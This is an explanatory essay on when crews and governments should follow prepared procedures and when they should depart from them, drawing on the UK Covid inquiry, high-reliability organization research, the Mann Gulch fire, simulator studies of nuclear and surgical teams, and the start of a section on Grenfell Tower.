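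WHO's general method carried over to Covid better than its individual recommendations did. Its experts recommended cheap, harmless measures even when the evidence was thin. They endorsed hand washing, for instance, although most trials had found no clear effect on influenza. They wanted governments to weigh the likely benefits of disruptive measures against the drawbacks before using them. Weighing the two is sensible for any virus, and both Hallett and Lee complain that governments did too little of it in 2020.

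But Macedo's emphasis on uncertainty can blur the difference between weak evidence that a measure works and evidence that it fails. Despite their doubts, WHO's experts wrote that the most effective way to mitigate a pandemic was to reduce contact between infected and uninfected people.

### What a week's delay cost in England

The UK inquiry examined the decisions of early 2020 in its second report, Hallett's *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (2025). The government let large events go ahead in the first half of March, including a rugby match at Twickenham on March 7 and four days of racing at Cheltenham, according to BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. The government introduced advisory restrictions on March 16 and the mandatory lockdown a week later.

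Hallett concluded that the response was often "too little, too late". She says in a summary, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025), that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 undoubtedly saved lives, but became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that by the time anyone in government considered a mandatory lockdown, it was already too late to avoid one.

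The finding that attracted the most attention was the executive summary's estimate that England would have had 48% fewer deaths in the first wave, or about 23,000 fewer, if lockdown had begun on or immediately after March 16. The inquiry counted first-wave deaths up to July 1.

The estimate is so large because the epidemic was growing very fast. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, one modeller put the doubling time in mid-March at between 3.7 and 4.2 days. At that rate, infections multiply by roughly 3.2 to 3.7 in a week. If everything else stayed the same, stopping the growth a week earlier would prevent about 70% of infections in the wave. The inquiry's figure may be lower because the advice of March 16 had already reduced some contacts, so an earlier lockdown would have prevented fewer infections.

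Another model gave a larger estimate. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* found that if England had introduced measures a week earlier, it would have had 74% fewer confirmed cases and 34,000 fewer deaths by June 1.

The inquiry's presentation of its figure drew criticism. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argued that the inquiry had treated speculative modelling as settled fact. The modelling came from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, whose projections had helped persuade the government to act in March 2020. The UK's statistics regulator also wrote to the inquiry about the claim. In the reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that the summary was too definitive in saying that modelling had "established" the reduction.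 The main report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect.

The estimate depends on how much of the fall in infections after March 23 modellers attribute to the lockdown. If people would have stayed at home anyway as the news grew worse, an earlier order would have saved fewer lives. The estimate also leaves out deaths after July 1, although people who escaped infection in the spring could still catch the virus in the winter. Nor does it count any harm from an extra week of lockdown. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because when infections double about every four days, stopping the growth a week sooner leaves fewer people ill in that wave.

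It is harder to show that following the 2011 strategy caused the delay. Its assumption that nobody could contain a pandemic may have discouraged officials from trying, but the inquiry also heard of other causes, any of which could have delayed a government with a much better plan by a week. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports that Hancock gave the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office a false impression of how well his department could cope, and that its most senior civil servant did not correct this. The modeller's witness statement says the government's scientific advisers wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups, which sometimes delayed important findings. In June 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked colleagues in a WhatsApp message why scientists who now favored an earlier lockdown had not made their worries public at the time.

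### Countries that kept closer to their plans

People who think the mistake was abandoning the plans often point to Sweden, which never ordered its population to stay at home. Its public health agency relied mainly on advice, and schools for younger children stayed open. British planners had intended something similar for influenza. But the Swedish government did use some compulsion. In March 2020 it limited public gatherings to 500 people and then to 50, and it soon banned visits to care homes.

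In its final report in February 2022, Sweden's official coronavirus commission considered the country's reliance on voluntary measures fundamentally correct, but said that Sweden should have taken more rigorous and intrusive action in February and March 2020. The commission had already concluded that Sweden failed to protect older people in care.

The death figures are just as mixed. *Excess mortality*, the number of deaths above the level expected from earlier years, avoids differences in how countries record COVID-19 deaths. Sweden had 7.7% more deaths in 2020 than its average for the previous four years, according to preliminary figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency. The excess was 1.5% in Denmark and 1.0% in Finland, and Norway had none. Spain and Belgium, which had strict lockdowns, recorded 18.1% and 16.2%. Over the three years from 2020 to 2022, Sweden's excess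 mortality was among the lowest in Europe and the gap with its neighbors narrowed, though the exact figures depend on how statisticians estimate expected deaths.

Sweden's neighbors are a fairer comparison than Spain or Belgium because they have similar health systems and living conditions, but they differed from Sweden in other ways. Sweden had unusually few deaths in 2019, so more frail people may have been alive when the pandemic began. Many families in Stockholm went skiing in the Alps in late February, and some brought the virus home before anyone was looking for it there. Norway, Denmark and Finland also acted early and began to reopen within weeks, so it is hard to separate the effects of compulsion and speed.

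South Korea and Taiwan followed plans too, but they had revised theirs after outbreaks of diseases much closer to COVID-19. Taiwan set up a national command center for epidemics after SARS, and on December 31, 2019, its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms. After MERS, South Korea changed its laws so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency and health officials could use phone and payment data to trace contacts. South Koreans also improvised within this system, for example by opening drive-through testing sites in February 2020.

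The Niskanen Center counted just over 900 confirmed COVID-19 deaths in South Korea in 2020, seven in Taiwan and nearly 350,000 in the United States. That is about 18 deaths per million people in South Korea, 0.3 in Taiwan and more than 1,000 in the United States. These results suggest that a well-prepared country could use contact tracing against this virus at least until vaccines arrived, despite the discouraging simulations for influenza.

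The plans do not fully explain why Taiwan and South Korea had so few deaths. Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could concentrate on arrivals by air and sea. Many people in both places were already used to wearing masks, and memories of SARS and MERS probably made them more willing to cooperate. Australia and Japan also kept deaths low in 2020, with just over 900 and fewer than 3,500 respectively, although neither had experienced a large outbreak of SARS or MERS. They did so with quite different policies, as Australia closed its borders and imposed strict lockdowns while Japan relied mostly on requests.

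### Different parts of the same plan

Within a fortnight in March 2020, Britain followed one part of its pandemic plan and abandoned another. On March 12, the government stopped routine testing and contact tracing in the community. The 2011 strategy called for a similar change once the virus was spreading widely, whether or not anyone had consulted it. On March 23, the government gave up the strategy's reliance on voluntary compliance. Hancock told Hallett that this reliance had been a deliberate policy, which ministers had reaffirmed as recently as 2017. In effect, officials acted for a time on an assumption that suited influenza better than COVID-19. The principle of proportionality suited both diseases and remained available throughout, but officials made little use of it and had done too little work on the harms of restrictions to apply it well.

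Separating the parts removes some of the disagreement. Hancock objects to the strategy's aim, while Lee objects that governments changed course without weighing costs and benefits. One can accept both criticisms and conclude that Britain should have tried to stop the virus while weighing the costs of each restriction. The British government's plans since then allow for both. The UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* promises services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, a set of prepared options for protecting communities, and a draft bill for ministers to consider in an emergency.

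The evidence cannot settle whether lockdowns did more good than harm. That depends on how many people would have stayed at home without an order, which nobody could observe, and on how you weigh a child's lost schooling against an older person's life. The evidence also cannot show how Britain would have fared if it had applied the 2011 strategy consistently. Sweden comes closest to a test of a mainly voluntary approach, and its own commission thought the country should have done more at the start.

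## What does research on high-reliability organizations say about following procedures?

The ministers who changed course in March 2020 had never managed a severe pandemic, but some people work with serious hazards every day. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, observed people at work in organizations that run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer accidents than expected. They called these *high-reliability organizations*. They began with aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the power grid of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. Members of the group later studied the same company's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon.

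In field studies of high-reliability organizations, the crews who adapted so well also followed a great many rules. The studies therefore only partly support the case for improvisation, although writers on management often cite them in its favor.

### Rules and rank on an aircraft carrier

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe following two aircraft carriers, USS Carl Vinson and USS Enterprise, through training off California and across the Pacific. Young crews launched and landed jets on a short, moving runway crowded with fueled aircraft and live weapons. Half the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months.

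The Navy had manuals for individual tasks, but none covered how to coordinate them on a busy deck. Rochlin and colleagues called the written guidelines "the book of historical errors", because they ruled out actions that had ended badly but gave little help in choosing the best action. A senior chief petty officer said, "You have to know it, but it rarely helps when you really need it." Crews learned the rest by practicing at sea before each deployment. When the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's practice period to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

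An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations people of different ranks argued and negotiated more like colleagues. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flights immediately if they saw a danger, without asking a superior. Officers might criticize the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong. The Navy had given permission beforehand, so a sailor who stopped a launch was following a rule rather than improvising.

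La Porte and Paula Consolini, in a 1991 paper, described three ways of working in such organizations. In routine periods, people followed rank and standard procedure. When the tempo rose, decisions passed to whoever had the relevant skill, regardless of rank. In an emergency, such as a fire on deck, crew members took up duties they had rehearsed many times. Authority therefore loosened as the work grew busier and tightened again when something went badly wrong. Anyone who cites carriers as an argument for improvising in a crisis has to account for the emergency mode, which depended on prepared roles.

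Familiar procedures also made mistakes easier to catch. Before each landing, separate teams set four braking engines to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. Up to a dozen people around the ship might be listening on the communication network for anything that did not fit the routine. By April 1987, pilots had landed on the Enterprise 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, without a recorded setting error that caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced sailors guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in 20 years. This kind of checking requires a routine, because listeners can notice a deviation only if they know what to expect.

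### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well organizations run them. These technologies are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

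Perrow thought the combination of complexity and tight coupling put managers in an impossible position over procedures. Complexity requires people on the spot who can work out what is wrong and improvise, but tight coupling requires central control and exact obedience, because there is no slack to absorb a mistake. He did not believe one organization could do both.

La Porte and Consolini's three modes partly answer the question, since a carrier's crew followed procedures at some times and improvised at others. This answer is most convincing on a flight deck, where everyone can see the tempo change and recognize a fire. It is less convincing in a control room where the operators do not yet know what kind of emergency they have.

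Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, but he found a series of close calls. He also questioned the faith in redundancy, because backups add parts that can fail in their own ways, and people may take less care when they believe someone else is checking. In 1966, a metal plate added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety measure came loose, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt. The braking engines on a carrier are a favorable case for redundancy, because the extra listeners were checking a simple setting and added no new machinery.

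The choice of cases is also a problem. The Berkeley group picked organizations with good records and looked for what they had in common. Without a comparable group with poor records, nobody can tell whether those features caused the safety. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, acknowledges that the units in the original studies were not necessarily representative even of their own organizations. For example, the Enterprise ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, around the time the researchers were admiring its flight operations. Rochlin and colleagues thought the cause might partly have been a difficult exercise that combined elements of two others.

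### Five principles and what they mean for a procedure

In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld traced reliability to what people notice and do from moment to moment, which they called "collective mindfulness", according to The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, an online summary of their paper. They divided it into five processes, which safety managers now know as the five principles. Each principle has a consequence for anyone who writes or uses procedures, although the three were not writing specifically about them.

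| Principle | What people do | What it implies for a written procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | They report small lapses and near misses, and distrust a long run of success | Revise it after near misses, and do not assume it is right because nothing has gone wrong yet |
| Reluctance to simplify | They seek out differing views and double-check their assumptions | Check that it matches the real equipment and situation before relying on it |
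| Sensitivity to operations | They keep a shared picture of what is happening now | Look at what each step actually did before moving to the next |
| Commitment to resilience | They practice containing surprises and recovering from them | Include ways to limit the damage if the main steps fail |
| Deference to expertise, which the 1999 paper called "underspecification of structures" | They let the person with the most relevant knowledge decide, whatever that person's rank | Leave room for whoever is in charge to hand a decision to someone who knows more |

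Weick gave examples in *Sense and Reliability*, an interview with Coutu. Workers who have to shut down a nuclear plant's air supply do not trust the blueprints, and look for valves or pipes added since they were drawn. Control-room operators recognize when a procedure is inappropriate and switch to a prepared one that fits better, which is a more modest skill than improvising.

Weick was more critical of plans. He told Coutu that most are too specific, and that the detail persuades people that the plan covers everything, so they stop looking for signs that it doesn't. Hallett made nearly the opposite complaint about the British influenza strategy, that its advice for the worst pandemics was too vague to act on. Both can be right, because a long description of the expected threat can mislead people if the threat turns out differently, but a detailed account of who can do what, and with which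 supplies, may still be useful.

The principles also require people to know why a step is there. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story, perhaps a legend, about a gun drill that included a procedure nobody could explain until a First World War veteran recognized it as a man holding the horses. The book uses the story to argue that high-reliability organizations probably keep obsolete steps too.

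The claim that the five principles produce safety is hard to test. People in reliable systems "assume that each day will be a bad day", according to *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of these ideas. But after an accident, an investigator can nearly always find someone who was too confident or ignored an expert, while the same conduct may go unnoticed in a year without accidents. In February 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship off Hawaii and sank it, killing nine people. According to the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), two crew members did not question their commander's actions although their jobs required it, and the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours.

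If that can happen, "high reliability" describes a crew's record and does not guarantee how it will behave in the future. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) makes the related criticism that scholars in this field have oversimplified the processes that undermine their own recommendations.

### The fire at Mann Gulch

The best-known study of a crew that failed to adapt is Weick's *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993). The crew were smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute to remote fires.

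On August 5, 1949, 16 smokejumpers took off from Missoula, Montana, for a fire in Mann Gulch, which lightning had probably started the day before. The temperature was 97°F. The spotters on the plane expected a *10:00 fire*, meaning one the crew could surround and isolate by ten o'clock the next morning. One man was airsick and did not jump. The others landed shortly after 4 p.m. and collected their equipment, but their radio had smashed because its parachute failed to open. They met Jim Harrison, a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours, and ate supper.

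At about 5:10 they set off along the south side of the gulch to surround the fire. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, had scouted ahead with Harrison and worried that the thick forest might be a "death trap". He told his second in command, William Hellman, to take the men across to the north side and down toward the river while he and Harrison had a quick meal. Dodge rejoined the front of the line at 5:40 and then saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead and was coming toward them.

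Dodge turned the men around and led them up a steep slope toward the ridge, through grass two and a half feet tall. The flames behind them were 30 feet high and were soon moving at about seven miles an hour. He shouted at the men to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down in the patch it had burned, where there would be little fuel left for the main fire.

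None of the men obeyed Dodge. By one account, Hellman said something like "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here." The men ran for the ridge, and Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey escaped unburned through a crevice in the rock. Dodge survived by lying in the ashes of his own fire. Hellman got over the ridge with severe burns and died the next day. In all, 13 men died, 12 smokejumpers and Harrison.

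### How sensemaking collapsed

*Sensemaking* is the process by which people work out what is happening while they are already acting. Weick argued that the crew's sensemaking failed before they had any clear decision to make. They had planned on a 10:00 fire and kept believing it was one as the evidence turned against it. The flames on the south slope looked fierce, but the foreman had stopped to eat and one of the men was taking photographs, and the others took their calm as evidence that the fire could not be serious.

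Their roles broke down at the same time. Normally the foreman walked in front and chose the route, while the second in command walked at the back, repeated orders and checked that everyone had understood them. When Hellman, the second in command, took the lead, nobody did his usual job. The line stretched out, and some men were unsure who was in charge. Weick argues that the men then lost their identity as firefighters when they were ordered to drop their tools. When Dodge lit his fire, they had no explanation for what he was doing and little reason to trust him. Weick describes this as a collapse in which people lose both their understanding of the situation and the means to rebuild it.

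People who do not know what is happening cannot sensibly judge whether the plan still fits. Even a good improvisation may be of little use if nobody else recognizes it. Dodge found a way to survive and offered it to everyone, but it saved only him.

He probably did not invent it from nothing. James Fenimore Cooper had described an escape fire in a novel of 1827, though there is no evidence that Dodge knew of it, and most of his experience was in forests, where the method would not have worked. But he would have known the Forest Service's four short guidelines for fire emergencies:

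- Start a backfire if you can.
- Get to the top of a ridge, where there is less fuel.
- Turn into the fire and try to work through it.
- Do not let the fire choose the spot where it hits you.

Dodge's fire fits all four general rules, though Weick admits this takes some stretching. If that is how Dodge thought of the fire, he was combining the rules in a way they did not describe.

Weick proposed four remedies for groups in this kind of danger. They should practice improvising, and each member should be able to picture the other roles well enough to take one over. They should doubt whether they fully understand what is going on, and they should be honest and trust each other enough to consider an order that seems strange. Sallee and Rumsey, who survived, had stayed together, and when Rumsey collapsed just short of safety, Sallee stood beside him until he got up.

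The evidence about what the men were thinking is thin, since nobody could ask the 13 who died why they ran. Weick took the facts from Norman Maclean's *Young Men and Fire* (1992), and Maclean began collecting documents only in 1976, long after Dodge's death. A member of the Forest Service's inquiry had also persuaded witnesses to change their testimony about the timing. A plainer explanation is that no one had taught the men about escape fires, and running for the ridge was not absurd, since two men reached it unhurt. The Forest Service later taught its firefighters about escape fires. This made Dodge's improvisation part of the prepared response, so that later crews would not have to understand it for the first time during a fire.

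Weick wrote in 1993 that no Forest Service firefighter had burned to death since Mann Gulch, but 14 firefighters died on Storm King Mountain in Colorado the following year. After a fire killed 19 more in Arizona in 2013, Parrish, Clark and Holloway returned to Weick's analysis in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (2020). They point out that researchers have mostly studied what happens after *enactment*, Weick's word for the actions through which people help create the situation they then have to interpret. Dodge's decision to put Hellman in the lead was one such action.

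Weick did not think people should wait to act until they understand everything. He told Coutu about a platoon of Hungarian soldiers who got lost in the Alps and found their way out with a map, then discovered that it showed the Pyrenees. He concluded that almost any old plan can help confused people start moving and learn from what happens. The story, which had appeared earlier as a poem by Miroslav Holub, is more an illustration than evidence. Following the wrong map could also have killed the soldiers, and the smokejumpers too got moving on a mistaken idea, that they faced a 10:00 fire.

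### Fixed roles and flexible tasks

American fire services now use the *Incident Command System*, which protects against some of what happened at Mann Gulch. Californian fire agencies developed it in the 1970s, after crews from different agencies had struggled to work together on large wildfires. Every incident has a commander, who can appoint people to run operations, planning, logistics and finance as the incident grows. The titles and duties are the same everywhere, so a role does not disappear when the person in it changes. The first officer at a kitchen fire may hold every post, and follows a set procedure to hand over command if a more senior officer takes charge.

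In 2001, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts published a study of the incident command system in a large Californian fire department. They found that its structure changed constantly, although it looked bureaucratic. Commanders created posts as a fire grew and dissolved them afterwards. People switched roles, and someone with special knowledge could make decisions for a time without a change in formal rank. When an attack on a fire failed, commanders could pull the crews back and reorganize them for a different approach.

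Bigley and Roberts also found that the department allowed crews to improvise with tools, rules and routines, but only within limits. The limits matter because a crew that breaks a window to let out smoke may draw the fire toward colleagues inside. Officers therefore had to keep their picture of the incident up to date and share it with one another. The commander could then let a crew choose its own method, as long as it stayed within its assignment and others knew what it was doing.

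This was a single department that fought fires every day. A shared structure of roles would also have helped in Exercise Crimson Contagion, where federal agencies disagreed about which of them was in charge. But it would not have corrected the main error in the British influenza strategy, because officials with clear roles could still have worked efficiently toward the wrong objective.

### Limits on workers or resources for experts

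People who disagree about procedures often have different ideas of what a rule is. In a 2013 literature review, the safety researchers Andrew Hale and David Borys distinguished two models of rules.

In one model, rules are limits on fallible workers. Experts decide in advance on the safest way to do a job, managers impose it, and a worker who departs from it commits a violation. The case for this model is strongest when the danger is rare or hard to see. Whoever wrote the rule may know of an accident that nobody on the shift has experienced, and a worker who takes a shortcut safely a hundred times may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Strict rules also help beginners and let people predict what their colleagues will do.

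In the other model, rules are resources that experts adapt. Nobody can foresee every situation when writing rules, and rules sometimes conflict, so competent workers must be able to tell when one does not apply. The "work to rule", a form of industrial action in which employees slow an organization down by following its rules exactly, is good evidence for this view. It works because the organization relies on employees to adapt the rules every day. Managers who hold this view want to know where practice differs from the rulebook, because a difference may mean that the rule is wrong.

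Hale and Borys saw strengths in both. They proposed that organizations monitor how people use rules and keep revising the rules with help from the workers who apply them.

Stephen Pyne, who fought fires for the National Park Service at the Grand Canyon, described a similar contrast between two American agencies. Park Service crews could usually decide for themselves when to set out, while Forest Service crews relied on dispatchers, specialists and rules. The Forest Service crews marveled at this freedom, while the Park Service crews marveled at how much force the Forest Service could use against a fire.

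Both models assume that either the person who wrote the rule or the person using it has relevant experience. In a new kind of crisis, neither may have it. A carrier's crew handled eight to ten thousand landings during a typical deployment and knew at once how each had gone. Ministers in March 2020 had no comparable practice and had to wait weeks to see how a decision affected the number of deaths.

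The most serious obstacle to applying the Berkeley research to crises that nobody has met before is that the sailors and firefighters were skilled at spotting departures from a pattern they knew well. They might notice sooner than other people that a crisis did not fit the plan, but they would not necessarily know what to do instead.

### Improvisations that managers never hear about

An organization can learn from people who adapt its rules only if it finds out what they did. Macpherson, Breslin and Akinci (2021), in *Organizational Learning From Hidden Improvisation*, interviewed 59 firefighters of various ranks in a large British fire service. They identified 34 events in which crews deliberately departed from normal procedure to solve an immediate problem. In 19 of these, any learning stayed with the people directly involved.

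One fire crew found a man struggling to stay afloat in a park pond. The procedure was to call for a boat if firefighters could not safely wade in. Two of the crew instead tied ropes around their waists, swam out in full firefighting gear and rescued him. Fearing a reprimand, the crew reported that they had only waded. Their service therefore had no reason to ask whether the procedure was too slow, or whether the two firefighters had been lucky not to drown.

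Six events led managers to reinforce the existing rules. In one, a crew commander without breathing apparatus went into a smoke-filled flat in a care home and carried out a resident, while a second firefighter followed alone. The commander asked for a review himself and blamed the service's new small vehicles, which held little water and in which crews could not put on their equipment on the way. The reviewers were more worried that such rescues were becoming a habit, and told crews to keep to the rules and call for more help.

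In six other events the lessons spread informally, and only three led to formal changes in procedure. One of the three arose from riots across the region. The service's rules dated from disturbances in the 1980s and required crews to enter a sealed-off area by a safe route under police protection. When the rioting spread too quickly for the police to protect crews this way, the senior fire commander passed control to officers who were working alongside the police and had more current information. These officers told crews not to connect their engines to hydrants, so that the crews could leave quickly, and let them go before a fire was completely out. The improvisation was too widespread to hide, and senior officers had taken part in it.

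Macpherson and colleagues found that trust mattered a lot in less visible cases. Firefighters were more candid with a middle manager they knew, who could then explain to senior managers why a crew had broken a rule. However, the researchers relied on firefighters' own accounts, most of which were about saving lives, and crews had less reason to volunteer accounts of improvising that had hurt someone.

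That makes another of their cases difficult to judge. At a suspected fire in a high-rise building, crews were supposed to assemble on the floor below with breathing apparatus and charged hoses. Experienced commanders often looked at the door of the flat first, expecting to find a burning pan. Senior managers noticed how often this happened. The officer who reviewed the procedure had commanded crews himself, and he persuaded his colleagues to remove the word "must" so that commanders had more discretion. But the service had written the original rules after a serious high-rise fire elsewhere. Many callouts to burning pans could show that the full procedure was usually unnecessary, but not whether crews would need it in another fire like the one that had prompted it.

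## What happens when crews stick to a procedure, and when they depart from it?

Firefighters describing their own improvisations are unlikely to mention many that went badly. Simulators partly solve this problem, because researchers can put several crews through the same emergency and record what each one does. Some simulator studies tested crews on emergencies that their written instructions covered, while others used emergencies that the instructions did not fully fit.

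### Checklists for known crises

In 2013 Alexander Arriaga and colleagues published a randomized trial of checklists for operating room emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. These emergencies happen often at a large hospital, but an individual doctor or nurse may rarely face one. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality funded the trial, which took place at three Boston-area hospitals, one of them a teaching hospital (AHRQ 2013).

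Seventeen teams handled 106 simulated crises. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the others, so the researchers could compare each team with itself. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the scenarios included a severe allergic reaction, an air bubble in the bloodstream, and malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to some anesthetics.

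Teams missed 6% of the critical steps when they had checklists and 23% when they did not. In a crisis with 20 such steps, a team would miss about one with checklists and four or five without. After the researchers adjusted for the hospital, the scenario, practice and fatigue, teams with checklists were 72% less likely to miss a step (95% confidence interval 58% to 82%). Every team did better with the checklists, and 97% of participants said they would want one used if they were the patient.

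The trial counted the steps teams missed and could not measure survival, because there were no patients. It also tested only crises for which the researchers had prepared a checklist, so it cannot show what happens when a team faces something that is not on any list, or picks the wrong list. Even so, the result should matter to people who distrust plans, because trained teams working from memory missed 23% of the important steps, and a crisis that is only partly familiar will still require many of the usual ones.

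### Emergencies that the procedures did not fit

Operators of American nuclear plants have to follow detailed written procedures in an emergency. One view in the early 1990s was that a crew would succeed if it could read each step and carry it out. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested that view for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Up to 11 crews at each of two plants went through two emergencies in a training simulator during their regular retraining. The researchers analyzed videotapes of 38 cases.

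In one emergency, coolant leaked from the reactor's high-pressure circuit into an adjacent low-pressure cooling system. The first alarms looked like those of a simpler leak inside the containment building, so crews following the procedures were led down the path for that kind of leak. At the first plant, crews eventually reached an instruction to find and stop the leak, with no method for doing so. The second plant had a suitable procedure, but eight of the nine crews had no permitted way to reach it. When six of them reached the step that could have led to it, the telltale radiation had not yet appeared, and the rules did not provide for going back. The other two never reached that step.

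The better crews looked for an explanation that would account for all the symptoms. One crew at the first plant noticed that a tank inside containment was taking in fluid, and considered each pipe that could be feeding it. The operators first suspected the seals on the main coolant pumps. No step told them to close the valves there, so they discussed the consequences first and agreed that it should do no harm. Closing the valves did not stop the leak. They then searched the alarm printout, found that pressure in the low-pressure system had risen before the reactor shut down, and worked out a likely route for the leak. About 45 minutes after the shutdown, they made sure that they did not need the pump they were about to isolate, and the shift supervisor called the duty officer to say what they proposed to do. Another crew had the same clue from the tank but never identified the source.

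At the second plant, three crews opened the procedure they could not officially reach, because they judged that it applied. Another crew wanted to start cooling and depressurizing the reactor, which was urgent because so much coolant was escaping. The criterion for moving to that procedure was a falling water level in one vessel, but the level was rising slightly. The supervising operator said he was making a judgment call and moved the crew on anyway. All of these operators broke a rule about how to get from one procedure to another, but they then followed the new procedure rather than inventing a response.

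Crews also differed in how they divided the work. Some stopped following the steps while everyone discussed the leak. Others split up, with one group continuing the procedure while another investigated and the supervising operator coordinated them. Crews that split up took an average of 33 minutes to reach the cooldown procedure, and the rest took 52. This suggests that a crew can keep following a plan while checking whether it fits. But the evidence is weaker than the averages make it seem, because Roth and colleagues pooled two plants, and most of the difference came from the second, where only two crews had split up. Crews also chose how to work, and more capable crews may have been more inclined to split up.

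### When departing from the text was wrong

In the other emergency, the reactor lost the water supply that carries heat away from it, and a relief valve leaked although it read as closed. Crews made both errors here, following instructions that did not fit the situation and abandoning ones that did.

At the first plant, a note in the procedure allowed operators to start emergency injection of cooling water if conditions "degraded". Injection would deal with the effects of the leaking valve, but it might delay the recovery of the normal water supply. Most crews did not realize they had this choice. The majority let conditions get worse until they met a criterion with more explicit instructions.

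At the second plant, crews restored the water supply by an unusual route and then returned to the standard procedure for a reactor shutdown. One of its steps was to close the valves the water was now flowing through. All eight crews that went through the procedure left the valves open. The people who wrote the procedures had foreseen such conflicts and, in background documents, told operators to use judgment. Even so, the researchers had heard of a crew that followed such a step in a training exercise and undid its own repair.

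A later step, which was harder to judge, told crews to start emergency injection if pressure in the reactor circuit was below a set value. Pressure was below that value for all seven crews that reached the step, but they all skipped it, reasoning that they had caused the drop by cooling the system quickly. Five crews were right to skip it, but the other two still had a leaking valve and needed the injection. An eighth crew had already started injection because of a different criterion, although it had no leak.

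At that step, following the written procedure would have been correct for two crews and wrong for five, so judgment was right more often. But the two kinds of error are not equally serious. Unnecessary injection could interrupt or delay the recovery of the water supply, whereas wrongly skipping it let conditions get worse during a leak. One of the two crews that needed injection recognized this later, when another measurement crossed its limit, but the other still had not when the simulation ended.

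Most crews discussed the decision before they skipped the step, and supervising operators usually asked the shift supervisor to approve it. In one crew without a leak, the supervising operator agreed that injection would not help but worried about getting into trouble for breaking the letter of the rules. Consultation helped crews collect evidence that only one person had seen. It did not guarantee a correct decision, because in one of the crews with a leak the shift supervisor also said that there wasn't one.

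Roth and colleagues concluded that even with detailed procedures, operators needed to work out for themselves what was happening and evaluate their response. They acknowledged the reasonable objection that procedures need not be the best response to every fault as long as they prevent a disaster. Crews that followed the procedures by rote would eventually have acted to prevent severe damage to the reactor core, but only after conditions had become much worse. The researchers picked emergencies that would expose gaps in the procedures, so the study cannot show how often such gaps matter in a real plant. In each scenario, about one crew in ten had difficulty finding the source of the problem, which is a reason not to rely on judgment alone.

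### How crews adapt

In a 1999 paper, Mary Waller analyzed ten airline flight crews in a simulator and recorded when they gathered information, set priorities and shared out tasks. Crews that did these things soon after an unexpected event performed better, but doing them more often was not associated with better performance.

In *The Benefits of Flexible Team Interaction During Crises*, Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller (2009) studied 14 nuclear control-room crews in a simulated crisis. They coded what crew members said and did, then used software to search for recurring sequences. The higher-performing crews had fewer, shorter and less complex patterns of interaction than average-performing crews. The researchers took this as evidence for adaptability and against standardized responses.

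Their finding is about how crew members dealt with each other, not whether they followed written procedures. Operators can follow a checklist exactly while talking to one another flexibly. Both studies were small, and neither could show that the behavior caused the better performance. A crew that understands the problem early may both perform better and have less to discuss.

*Shedding Light on Team Adaptation* (Georganta, Stracke and colleagues, 2022) reports two laboratory experiments with 144 teams and 504 participants. Teams that had adapted to a change before did no better at adapting than teams that had not. The researchers suggest that shared experience of any kind, routine or not, may give a team what it needs to adapt. Laboratory teams have far less time together than fire crews, so this does not refute Weick's advice that crews should practice improvising, but it is a reason to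 test such training before relying on it.

### "Stay put" at Grenfell Tower

A real emergency usually involves only one crew, so nobody can see how another crew would have performed. Official investigations can still establish which assumption failed, what evidence of the failure was available, and how long people took to change their approach.

A fire started in a fourth-floor flat in Grenfell Tower in London shortly before 1 a.m. on June 14, 2017. The emergency services told residents who called to stay in their flats unless the fire was affecting them. The advice was based on the assumption that concrete walls and fire doors would keep a fire in the flat where it started. BBC News' *Grenfell Tower* explains that when they do, staying put keeps hundreds of people off the stairs while firefighters are coming up them.

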